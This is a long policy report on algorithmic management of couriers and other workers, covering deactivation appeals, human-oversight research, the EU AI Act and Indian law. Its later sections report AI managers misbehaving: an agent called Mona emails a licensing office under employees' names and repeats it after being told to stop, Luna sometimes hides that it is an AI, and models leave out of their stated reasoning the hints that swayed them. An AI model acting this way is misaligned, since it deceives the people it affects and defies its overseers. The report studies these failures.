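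The earlier figures work out at about 2,500 dollars per reactivated driver. The typical reactivated driver in the Seattle study had waited 111 days, which would come to 22,200 dollars at the default rate of 200 dollars a day. Many drivers earn less than that rate, and some probably gave up part of their claim to get back to work quickly, but reinstatement clearly did not fully compensate most of them.

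Even with a union's help, an appeal can be slow. Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly 10 years, lost his account in September 2022 after two drunk passengers attacked him and called the police. The police found he was not at fault. Uber did not respond until March 2023 and reactivated him in August. A deadline like the directive's two weeks would have helped him more than a better hearing.

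The union's staff also had to prove what each driver had earned, and a driver who can't open the app can't see her earnings history. Where the app still worked, staff photographed 12 weeks of statements from the driver's phone and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built software that imports the data instead, which cut the time for a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. Couriers who use the GDPR's right to a copy of their data may likewise receive the records but still have to turn them into a claim.

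Other American rules give drivers less. Seattle has had a separate law for delivery and other app workers since 2025, and 249 people had asked the city about it by March 2026. City staff helped over 30 of them get reactivated and made companies repeat the procedure in more than 20 cases, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*. Until the end of May 2027, the office may check only whether a company gave notice, shared its records and followed the required steps. It may not check whether the reason for a deactivation was permissible, according to the city's guide to the *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. A worker who wants to contest the reason must first use the company's own challenge procedure, and can then sue.

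In California, a 2020 ballot measure requires platforms to offer an appeals process, but no state agency is responsible for enforcing it, LAist reports. Uber promises on its website that a real person evaluates each appeal, according to the Miami Herald. Drivers' representatives allege that Uber rejects appeals automatically and that drivers who ask questions get chatbots, and a lawsuit filed this year will test the company's process. New York City passed a stronger law, which bars platforms from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation, but a federal court has blocked it, and unions are asking an appeal court to revive it (Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*).

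### Can a person spot the software's mistake?

The American appeals happen after a worker complains. European law also relies on a person who checks the software before or while it makes a decision, and many researchers doubt that this works. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow wrong advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart.

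Green argued that such rules can therefore do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to the employee who approved its decision. He proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the task, and that the planned oversight has been proven to work, before using the algorithm.

Recent experiments mostly support his view of how people behave. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90 percent of cases, although they could see the candidates' details and were free to ignore the AI.

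Reviewers can miss more errors when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them, presumably because finding an error meant more work. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. Scepticism about AI was the best predictor of a person's performance. A platform employee who must write a report to lift a block, but can confirm it with a click, has a similar reason not to look closely.

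Experts make these mistakes too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six medical cases, with advice from a chatbot, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the other doctors, whose advice had no planted errors.

Discrimination is especially hard to catch one case at a time. In a 2024 experiment for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals to decide on job or loan applicants. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

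One reply to Green comes from real decisions rather than experiments. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software that scores calls to a child welfare hotline by risk once displayed wrong scores because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with other information, such as what the caller had said, which a platform employee who sees only a fraud flag cannot do.

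Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice when they made checking the advice easier than doing the task unaided. Earlier studies by other researchers had found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The 2023 findings suggest that someone reviewing a face check needs the two photographs side by side rather than a sentence saying that the software found a low match.

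Even that would not catch every mistake. In a 2014 study, White and colleagues tested how well Australian passport officers could match a photo to the person in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6 percent of genuine ones. An employee who looked carefully at Anita's dark selfie could still decide that it showed another woman. The software's result may also have influenced him before he looked.

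Green's argument is weaker against appeals than against routine approval. The employee who confirms a flag normally has the same evidence as the software, but in an appeal the worker can add the police's conclusion, a photo of the delivered package or the dark stairwell. The experiments above don't test this, because no candidate or patient could talk to the person deciding. They are good evidence against relying on routine approval, such as the click that the Amsterdam appeal court dismissed in Uber's case, but they don't show that hearing the worker is pointless.

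### What drivers learned from their own data

Workers rarely get their accounts back by obtaining a copy of their data, but combining many workers' data can reveal what no individual explanation would. The best example is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), for which Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange to collect the responses to access requests by 258 British Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

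Until 2023, Uber paid British drivers by time and distance and took a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25 percent. It then introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, but the drivers' data still contained the fares, so the researchers could calculate Uber's share.

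Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company had claimed, but the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber took more than half. It took the largest shares on expensive trips. Drivers' hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job, fell from 22.20 pounds in the year before the change to 19.06 pounds in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Excluding waiting time, as Uber prefers, it fell only from 37.01 to 35.91 pounds. Of the 114 drivers with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

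The researchers also tested whether experience still helped drivers guess what a trip would pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. They measured accuracy with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored minus 54 for 2023, far worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern, as long as Uber does not change it again.

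The study does not prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers who had problems with Uber were probably more likely to join the study. The 258 drivers are also a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 in Britain. The findings on Uber's share are firmer, because the pricing system sets it directly.

*FairFare* (2025), an American project, collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 before tips. These averages cover nearly eight years and different pricing systems, so they do not isolate the effect of any particular change on the split.

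Getting the British data took a lot of work. Uber typically sent each driver 40 to 45 files, with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers had to match them by time. One field stopped showing the passenger's fare for a year, which left a gap just before the change they wanted to study. Binns and colleagues write that platforms often responded only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers. A driver alone would have had little chance of finding the pattern, and a truthful explanation of one fare would not have revealed it either.

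It is unclear whether any of this changed Uber's decisions. In December 2024 Uber began showing British drivers its average weekly share, but still not its share of each trip. By then, drivers, journalists and researchers had all been pressing it on the subject. The data have more clearly affected campaigns and litigation, including the collective claim in Amsterdam over dynamic pay.

### New York City's hiring law

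Disclosure rules can help workers only if companies comply. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the clearest test of a disclosure rule with weak enforcement. An employer that uses software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least 10 business days in advance. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The law does not entitle rejected candidates to the reasons for the decision or to a human review.

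The city's rules apply the law only where the software's score alone determines the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. Employers can therefore avoid the law by declaring that a recruiter weighs the score along with other factors. The word "solely" in the GDPR creates the same problem, but under the city's rules nobody asks the employer to prove what the recruiter did.

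In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some use no such software and others may have decided that the rules did not cover them. An outsider can't tell which of these explanations applies to an employer, so the law doesn't give candidates the information they would need to complain.

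The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined New York City's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring software. When auditors called the city's helpline with test questions about hiring software, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

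The helpline does not explain that last difference, because both teams looked at the same companies. The department apparently did not know what to look for or did not look hard enough. European authorities, which must now check whether platforms state the "relative importance" of each factor, could make the same mistake. Seattle's law for app workers at least requires companies to send the city data every quarter, so city inspectors do not have to wait for complaints.

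### When a second look corrects mistakes

The most important condition for effective human review seems to be that the reviewer has information the software lacked. The Allegheny staff, who had the caller's account, did better than people in experiments who had only the software's advice and the same file. For couriers, this means that the worker has to learn the accusation and respond to it before the reviewer decides. Explanations help most at this stage, because without one Anita would not know to mention the stairwell.

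More time also helps, but it is not enough. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people given more seconds per case moved further away from a wrong prediction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice if, for example, they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Participants disliked this method, and it slows the work down, so a platform with a large backlog of flags would probably not use it unless required to.

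The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Workers in Texas generally had to appeal through the app or to call centre staff with little authority to overturn decisions. In Washington State, a company that refuses to settle faces a panel that can overrule it and award back pay. A company that has to pay for each day of a wrongful block has a reason to give its reviewers the time and information they need. The experiment with paid reviewers suggests that bonuses for employees would not have the same effect.

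The evidence that people often approve wrong advice is strong, because randomized experiments have found it in several professions, though few involved actual platform staff. The evidence for represented appeals is moderate. The 80 percent in Seattle comes from verified cases, but nobody assigned drivers at random to appeal with or without a union, so the union's skill, the choice of cases and the just cause standard could each explain part of the result. The evidence that disclosure alone corrects decisions is the weakest.

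Seattle may provide more evidence. From 1 June 2027, its labour office will be able to investigate whether a company had a permissible reason for deactivating an app worker, after more than two years in which it could check only the procedure. If many more workers get their accounts back after that date, with the same office and the same companies, it will be the best evidence yet that a review has to examine the reason for a deactivation as well as the procedure.

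## Which rules cover algorithmic managers outside platform work?

The Platform Work Directive and India's gig-worker laws do not cover ordinary warehouse, call-centre or office staff, although many of their employers use similar software. In an EU survey published in October 2026, 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 percent named performance monitoring among their uses, according to Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026). Because the 42 percent covers AI as well as algorithmic management, the share of companies that manage staff by algorithm may be lower. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes managerial decisions about people and can give its reasons in ordinary language, may appear first in an office or call centre, where most work is already done through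 a computer.

### What employees can already rely on

Suppose Anita leaves delivery work and becomes an order picker in a warehouse near Berlin. Software sets her hourly target, times her scans and ranks her against her colleagues. After three slow weeks, the software recommends a formal warning, which her supervisor signs.

If the company then dismisses her, she is better protected than a courier with a blocked account. A German employer must first consult the works council, if there is one, and then dismiss her in writing. Once she has worked there for six months, all but the smallest companies also need a reason that a labour court will accept.

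The law does much less about her target. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the supervisor really made the decision to warn her, and the software's record of her scans may be accurate. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can satisfy data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. They also cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family, though stressful workplaces may be more likely to install it. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish article on AI at work, reports that in the worst cases even a worker's supervisor can't explain the basis of a decision.

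Her works council can do more. In Germany an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so the council could reject the scan timer until the company changes the targets. Spanish works councils have no such veto. EU law also requires larger employers to inform and consult staff about major changes in how work is organised, and Recital 92 of the AI Act confirms that the Act leaves those duties in place (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 92*). These rules do little for employees without representatives.

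### What the AI Act requires of employers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it and in this case is the employer.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not use software to detect irritation in an agent's voice. The ban does not cover software that scores only the words in a transcript.

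Most of the other protection depends on whether a system counts as high-risk. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, the high-risk list in Annex III includes AI for recruiting staff, deciding on their terms, promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating them, and assigning tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Software that sends the nearest picker to the next shelf might therefore fall outside the list, while software that gives the heaviest orders to the fastest picker would fall within it. The Act covers only AI systems, and a fixed rule that three late arrivals trigger a warning is probably not one, although it is algorithmic management.

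Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

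This is weaker than the Platform Work Directive's rule on blocked accounts because it doesn't require a person to make each decision. An employer could assign one trained person to oversee a system that issues hundreds of warnings a month. That person must have the authority to stop a warning, but the two articles don't set a minimum time per case or give Anita a right to have her warning reviewed.

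Article 26 also requires the employer to tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at work. The employer must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. Neither duty expressly covers the factors the system uses or their relative importance, which a platform must disclose to couriers. The employer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These could be valuable evidence in a labour court, but the article does not entitle Anita to see them.

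She would learn more from Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

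Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that the article matters only for people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. That group is still important because the supervisor's signature that may defeat Anita's GDPR claim does not defeat a claim under Article 86. But she would have to show that a warning affects her significantly, which is easier if it is a step towards dismissal. Article 86 also gives her no right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

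### Did the right to an explanation move to 2027?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them for employment systems to 2 December 2027. It did so because delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the preamble reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

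The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86. As printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so workers have formally had the right to an explanation since then.

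If a worker invokes Article 86 of the EU AI Act now, the employer can argue that it concerns high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The worker can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

The employer has a stronger argument under the amended Article 111. For high-risk systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system that manages workers today falls into that group. On a literal reading, no private employer owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 until that date, and one that keeps its old software may not owe one afterwards either. A court could still read the transitional rule more narrowly to keep Article 86 from having no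 effect for 16 months, but the wording favours the employer.

The exemption may also cover new customers. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the grace period depends on whether at least one unit of the system was on the market in time. A warehouse that installs a 2026 product in 2029 could therefore be exempt from the duties if the design has not changed. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

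How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. A scoring model that an employer does not change for ten years could stay exempt for all ten. An AI manager built on a language model would probably lose the exemption sooner, because companies replace such models often and a new one can change how the system behaves. If courts treated each replacement as routine maintenance, the most capable systems would keep the exemption too.

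Penalties also vary by provision. An employer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not among the provisions with that ceiling, so national law sets the penalty for refusing an explanation. The amendment makes an exception where the same company develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it. The EU's AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises such systems and can fine breaches of any applicable provision, but it supervises employers only if they belong to the same company or group as the developer. An AI developer that managed its staff with a system built on its own model would answer to the AI Office, while a call centre that rented the same system would answer to a national authority. Several governments had still not appointed all their national authorities when the Future of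 Privacy Forum reviewed progress in the summer of 2026.

### The Parliament's proposal and the Quality Jobs Act

In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to ask the Commission for a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workers. It wanted the law to require humans to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline, and to give workers a right to an explanation of decisions that software makes or supports. It also called for bans on processing data about workers' emotions, their private communications and their location outside working hours. Much of this resembles the Platform Work Directive. The Parliament can only request such a law because it can't propose one itself.

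The Commission has taken up algorithmic management in its planned Quality Jobs Act, and opened a second round of consultation with employers and unions in July 2026. The planned law also deals with telework and the right to disconnect, but AI and algorithms in personnel management form one of its most important chapters, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December.

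Even if the Commission adopts the proposal, the Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and national laws were due five years later. At that pace, a warehouse worker would get similar rights at the end of 2031, if her government met the deadline. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels lobbying office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the reforms, Demokraatti reports.

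### Should the platform rules cover everyone?

Unions argue that a worker's rights should depend on how software manages her, whether or not the work comes through an app. The European Trade Union Confederation has long called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work. Aloisi and De Stefano make a similar case and call for risk assessments before and during use, bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Employers would stay responsible for software they buy from outside suppliers.

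They also want collective bargaining over whether and how an employer introduces a system, because telling workers shortly before installation gives them no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. This suggests that consultation need not slow companies down, but three firms are a small sample, and firms willing to take part probably had good relations with their staff.

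BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, opposes new legislation. It argues that existing laws on data protection, health and safety, consultation and AI already cover algorithmic management, and that more rules would add costs and legal uncertainty, especially for small firms. Employers can also point out that employees, unlike most platform workers, usually have a manager to talk to and protection against dismissal.

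Employers are right that a dismissed warehouse picker needs the extra rules less than a courier whose account is blocked does. Their claim that existing law is enough is weaker for targets, shifts and scores, which dismissal law rarely covers. This claim also relies on AI Act duties that will not apply for another year and may never apply to software already in use. Employers supported that delay, so they can hardly cite these duties as protection workers have today.

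Copying the directive word for word would cover too many decisions, though, because it lets couriers ask for an explanation of any decision that software supports. A warehouse picker might handle 800 items in a shift, each assigned by software, so a warehouse with 500 pickers would produce 400,000 such decisions a day. A law for all workers would do better to limit individual explanations to decisions on pay, targets, shifts, discipline and dismissal, and leave the allocation of single tasks to general disclosure and works councils. Requiring a person to decide on dismissals would be a small change for most employers, because a manager normally signs them already.

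### The international convention on platform work

The convention that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted in June 2026 covers only platform work, so it would not help a warehouse picker either. Drafts for the negotiations included duties to tell workers about automated systems and to let them have a person review certain automated decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify the convention as a global minimum for gig workers. It would matter most in countries that have no such law, since EU governments must already implement the directive.

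A convention binds only the states that ratify it, and no state had ratified this one by early November. ILO members must put a new convention before their parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but they need not ratify it. India has never ratified the ILO's two main conventions on the right to organise and to bargain collectively, of 1948 and 1949, so early ratification of this one is far from certain.

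### India outside platforms

India has no law on algorithmic management outside platform work. When a customer in Bengaluru orders groceries through an app, a picker in a small warehouse packs them and a courier delivers them. The same software may time both workers, but only the courier can use Karnataka's gig-worker act.

If the picker is an employee, she is covered by the Industrial Relations Code, 2020, which took effect on the same day as the Code on Social Security. An employer with at least 20 workers must have a grievance committee, with equal numbers of employer and worker representatives, that decides within 30 days. Employers must give 21 days' notice before they change certain working conditions, including wages and hours. A dismissed worker can go to an industrial tribunal, which can order the employer to take her back. That is more than Karnataka's act expressly gives the courier.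 But many pickers work for labour contractors, so the company that runs the software may not have to answer their complaints.

None of these rules requires the employer to disclose what its software measured. The changes that require notice do not clearly include a higher picking target. The Code's definition of a worker excludes managers, as well as supervisors who earn above a set wage.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act adds little, because it gives people a right to a summary of their data only if they consented to its processing, and it lets employers process staff data for employment purposes without consent. An employer in Bengaluru that relies on this employment rule can score an office worker every day, and the act does not require it to tell her which data it used.

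## Which of these rights would still work against a more capable AI manager?

Lawmakers wrote the EU directive and the Indian acts with narrow software in mind, such as a dispatch system that ranks couriers or a fraud check that compares two faces. An AI manager built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can do all these jobs at once, decide which facts matter in each case, and write a polished letter about the result. A few companies put such systems in charge of people in 2026, mostly as experiments.

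### AI managers in 2026

The best-documented AI manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and interviewed job applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

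In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). People at the lab told Luna to search for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna first recommended a warning and moved to dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

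Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona hires staff and orders supplies, according to Euronews (2026). A barista there said the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself (Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). Rights to explanation and review would do little to help him, since he has no particular decision to dispute. The Platform Work Directive would not cover him anyway, because the café does not organise his work through an app.

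On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents post tasks, then choose and pay people to do them. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that nearly 600,000 people had registered, but registrations are weak evidence of how much paid work there is. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

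Companies leave more for these agents to decide than they leave to Anita's delivery app. Wolt listed four inputs to a job offer. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), older automated systems follow predefined workflows, whereas AI agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion. "Make a profit" is a very vague instruction. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, most of them without human input. The shop has about three employees, and a system doing the same job for thousands of people would make many decisions an hour.

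Luna is not yet a very capable manager. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, and an employee described it to Pirate Wires (2026) as "a damn near non-entity". A better system would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have no fixed list of criteria for its decisions.

### General disclosure without a list of factors

The directive requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their decisions and how much each one matters. Nobody could have written that list for Luna in advance, because it might have cited different factors for different employees. When it finally recommended dismissing one, it cited lateness, breaches of spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability, according to TechFeed's Japanese digest of an article by the news site The Decoder.

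An employer could still disclose the instructions it gave the system, the documents and data the system can read, the actions it can take, and the name and version of the model. Even the model's name and version can be hard to establish from outside. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star reports Claude Opus 4.8.

An AI manager's instructions are a poor guide to its behaviour. Luna's handbook called for a warning after the third late arrival, but Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 and let the others pass. In Stockholm, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name. After people at the lab told it to stop, it did the same under a colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required companies to describe the procedure they actually apply,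 so a handbook that the system ignores would not meet that requirement.

Employers could disclose test results instead. They can give the system hundreds of invented cases that differ in one respect and count how often its answer changes. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which people and language models play a manager who assigns each project either to an AI system or to a human worker. The manager knows how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project, so a series of choices shows how much weight the manager gives to accuracy and to enjoyment. A platform could measure the weight of ratings, speed and refused jobs in the same way, and publish the results without revealing a formula. No authority has ruled on whether such results would count as the "relative importance" of each factor.

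Published test results would go out of date with every new model. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of white Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced the white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Its GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured the Black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. A company that switched models without new tests would be publishing figures about a system it no longer used. Telangana's rule on 14 days' notice of material changes would therefore matter more with an AI manager than with dispatch software, if replacing the model counts as a material change.

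### Do a model's stated reasons match what it did?

An AI manager can give every worker an individual explanation at almost no cost, in any language and at any length she likes. It is harder to establish whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Similarly, a district manager's remark that he has too many couriers could tip the decision against Anita, and her letter might mention only her selfie.

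Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, studied explanations that tell a person what would have changed the result, the kind the CJEU suggested might be enough. The language models usually proposed changes much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they often proposed one too small to alter their own answer. Anita might therefore send the second selfie requested in the letter and still be blocked.

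Larger models are better at identifying changes to a text that would alter their own classification of it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text just enough to change their own classification. The researchers gave each edited text back to the same model to see whether its answer changed. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. The largest models had around 70 billion parameters and came from families released in 2024, so the trend is weak evidence of how today's best systems would score.

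These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Kalyvas and colleagues tested whether a model, when asked, can find a change that matters, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a model mentions an influence without being asked about it. A more capable AI manager might pass the first test easily and still leave out the district manager's remark.

The way a company asks for explanations also matters. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits looked more like what a human would choose but changed the model's answer less often. An employer that refined its letters until workers found them convincing could unintentionally make them less true. Asking for reasons can even alter the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that, in experiments on risky choices, asking for a one-sentence explanation made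 most models choose more like a purely rational decision-maker, while asking for a long mathematical one often reduced that effect. So an explanation that the company requests a week later may describe a different process from the one that blocked the account. It would be safer to have the system write its reasons before the decision takes effect and to store them.

A model's stated reasons still have some value. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanations, although the size of the benefit depended on the test. There is strong evidence that a model's reasons can be incomplete, but these experiments used quizzes, gambles and short texts, so it is unknown how often the reasons mislead in decisions about workers.

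### Checking the reasons against other evidence

A record of what the system read is the easiest check. Luna's final recommendation would have looked like the agent's own idea without the logs that Andon Labs described. They showed that people had prompted it more than once, and that it had never recorded 11 of the late arrivals. For Anita, a record would show whether the system had the right photograph and whether anyone had told it to cut the number of couriers, but it could not show which of these inputs determined the decision.

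Running the case again with one fact changed can help test whether the letter fully explained the decision. The platform could replace Anita's dark selfie with a clear one, then also remove the jump in her location. If the system still blocked her, the letter left something out. One run is not enough, because the same model can answer differently each time. Even three runs may not reveal this variation, since a model that recommends dismissal 80 percent of the time will recommend it in all three runs about half the time.

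Andon Labs replayed Luna's case three times on each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20 percent of runs. The employee's record was the same throughout, so whether he kept his job depended partly on which model the company had chosen. He could not have learned this from a letter about his lateness.

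Re-running a decision requires the exact model, instructions and stored memory, which the employer or its supplier controls and may delete. A platform could argue that a court's power to order disclosure covers only existing files and does not oblige the company to run new experiments. Neither the directive nor Karnataka's act settles this question.

Some faults appear only in statistics. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the white and Black candidates differently in 5.8 percent of pairs, favouring the white candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443. A rejected Black applicant who asked for a re-run with a white name would nearly always have got the same answer and concluded that the system was fair.

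But statistical comparisons need data on many people. Suppose a platform blocks 5 percent of one group of couriers and 7 percent of another. An analyst would need records for roughly 2,200 couriers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. A regulator examining Uber could get that many records, but three people in a shop are too few for such a test and would have to rely on logs and re-runs.

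### How many human reviewers would it take?

Suppose an AI manager makes five decisions a day about each of 10,000 warehouse workers, on matters such as shifts, targets, bonuses and warnings. Suppose also that 100 of these 50,000 daily decisions are serious, such as suspensions, pay cuts and formal warnings, and that a reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases. These figures are assumptions, since no company has published real ones.

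| What people review | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, with some care | 50,000 | 6 | 715 |
| Every decision, with a glance and a click | 50,000 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Serious decisions only | 100 | 30 | 8 |
| Serious decisions and a 1 percent sample of the rest | 599 | 30 or 6 | 15 |

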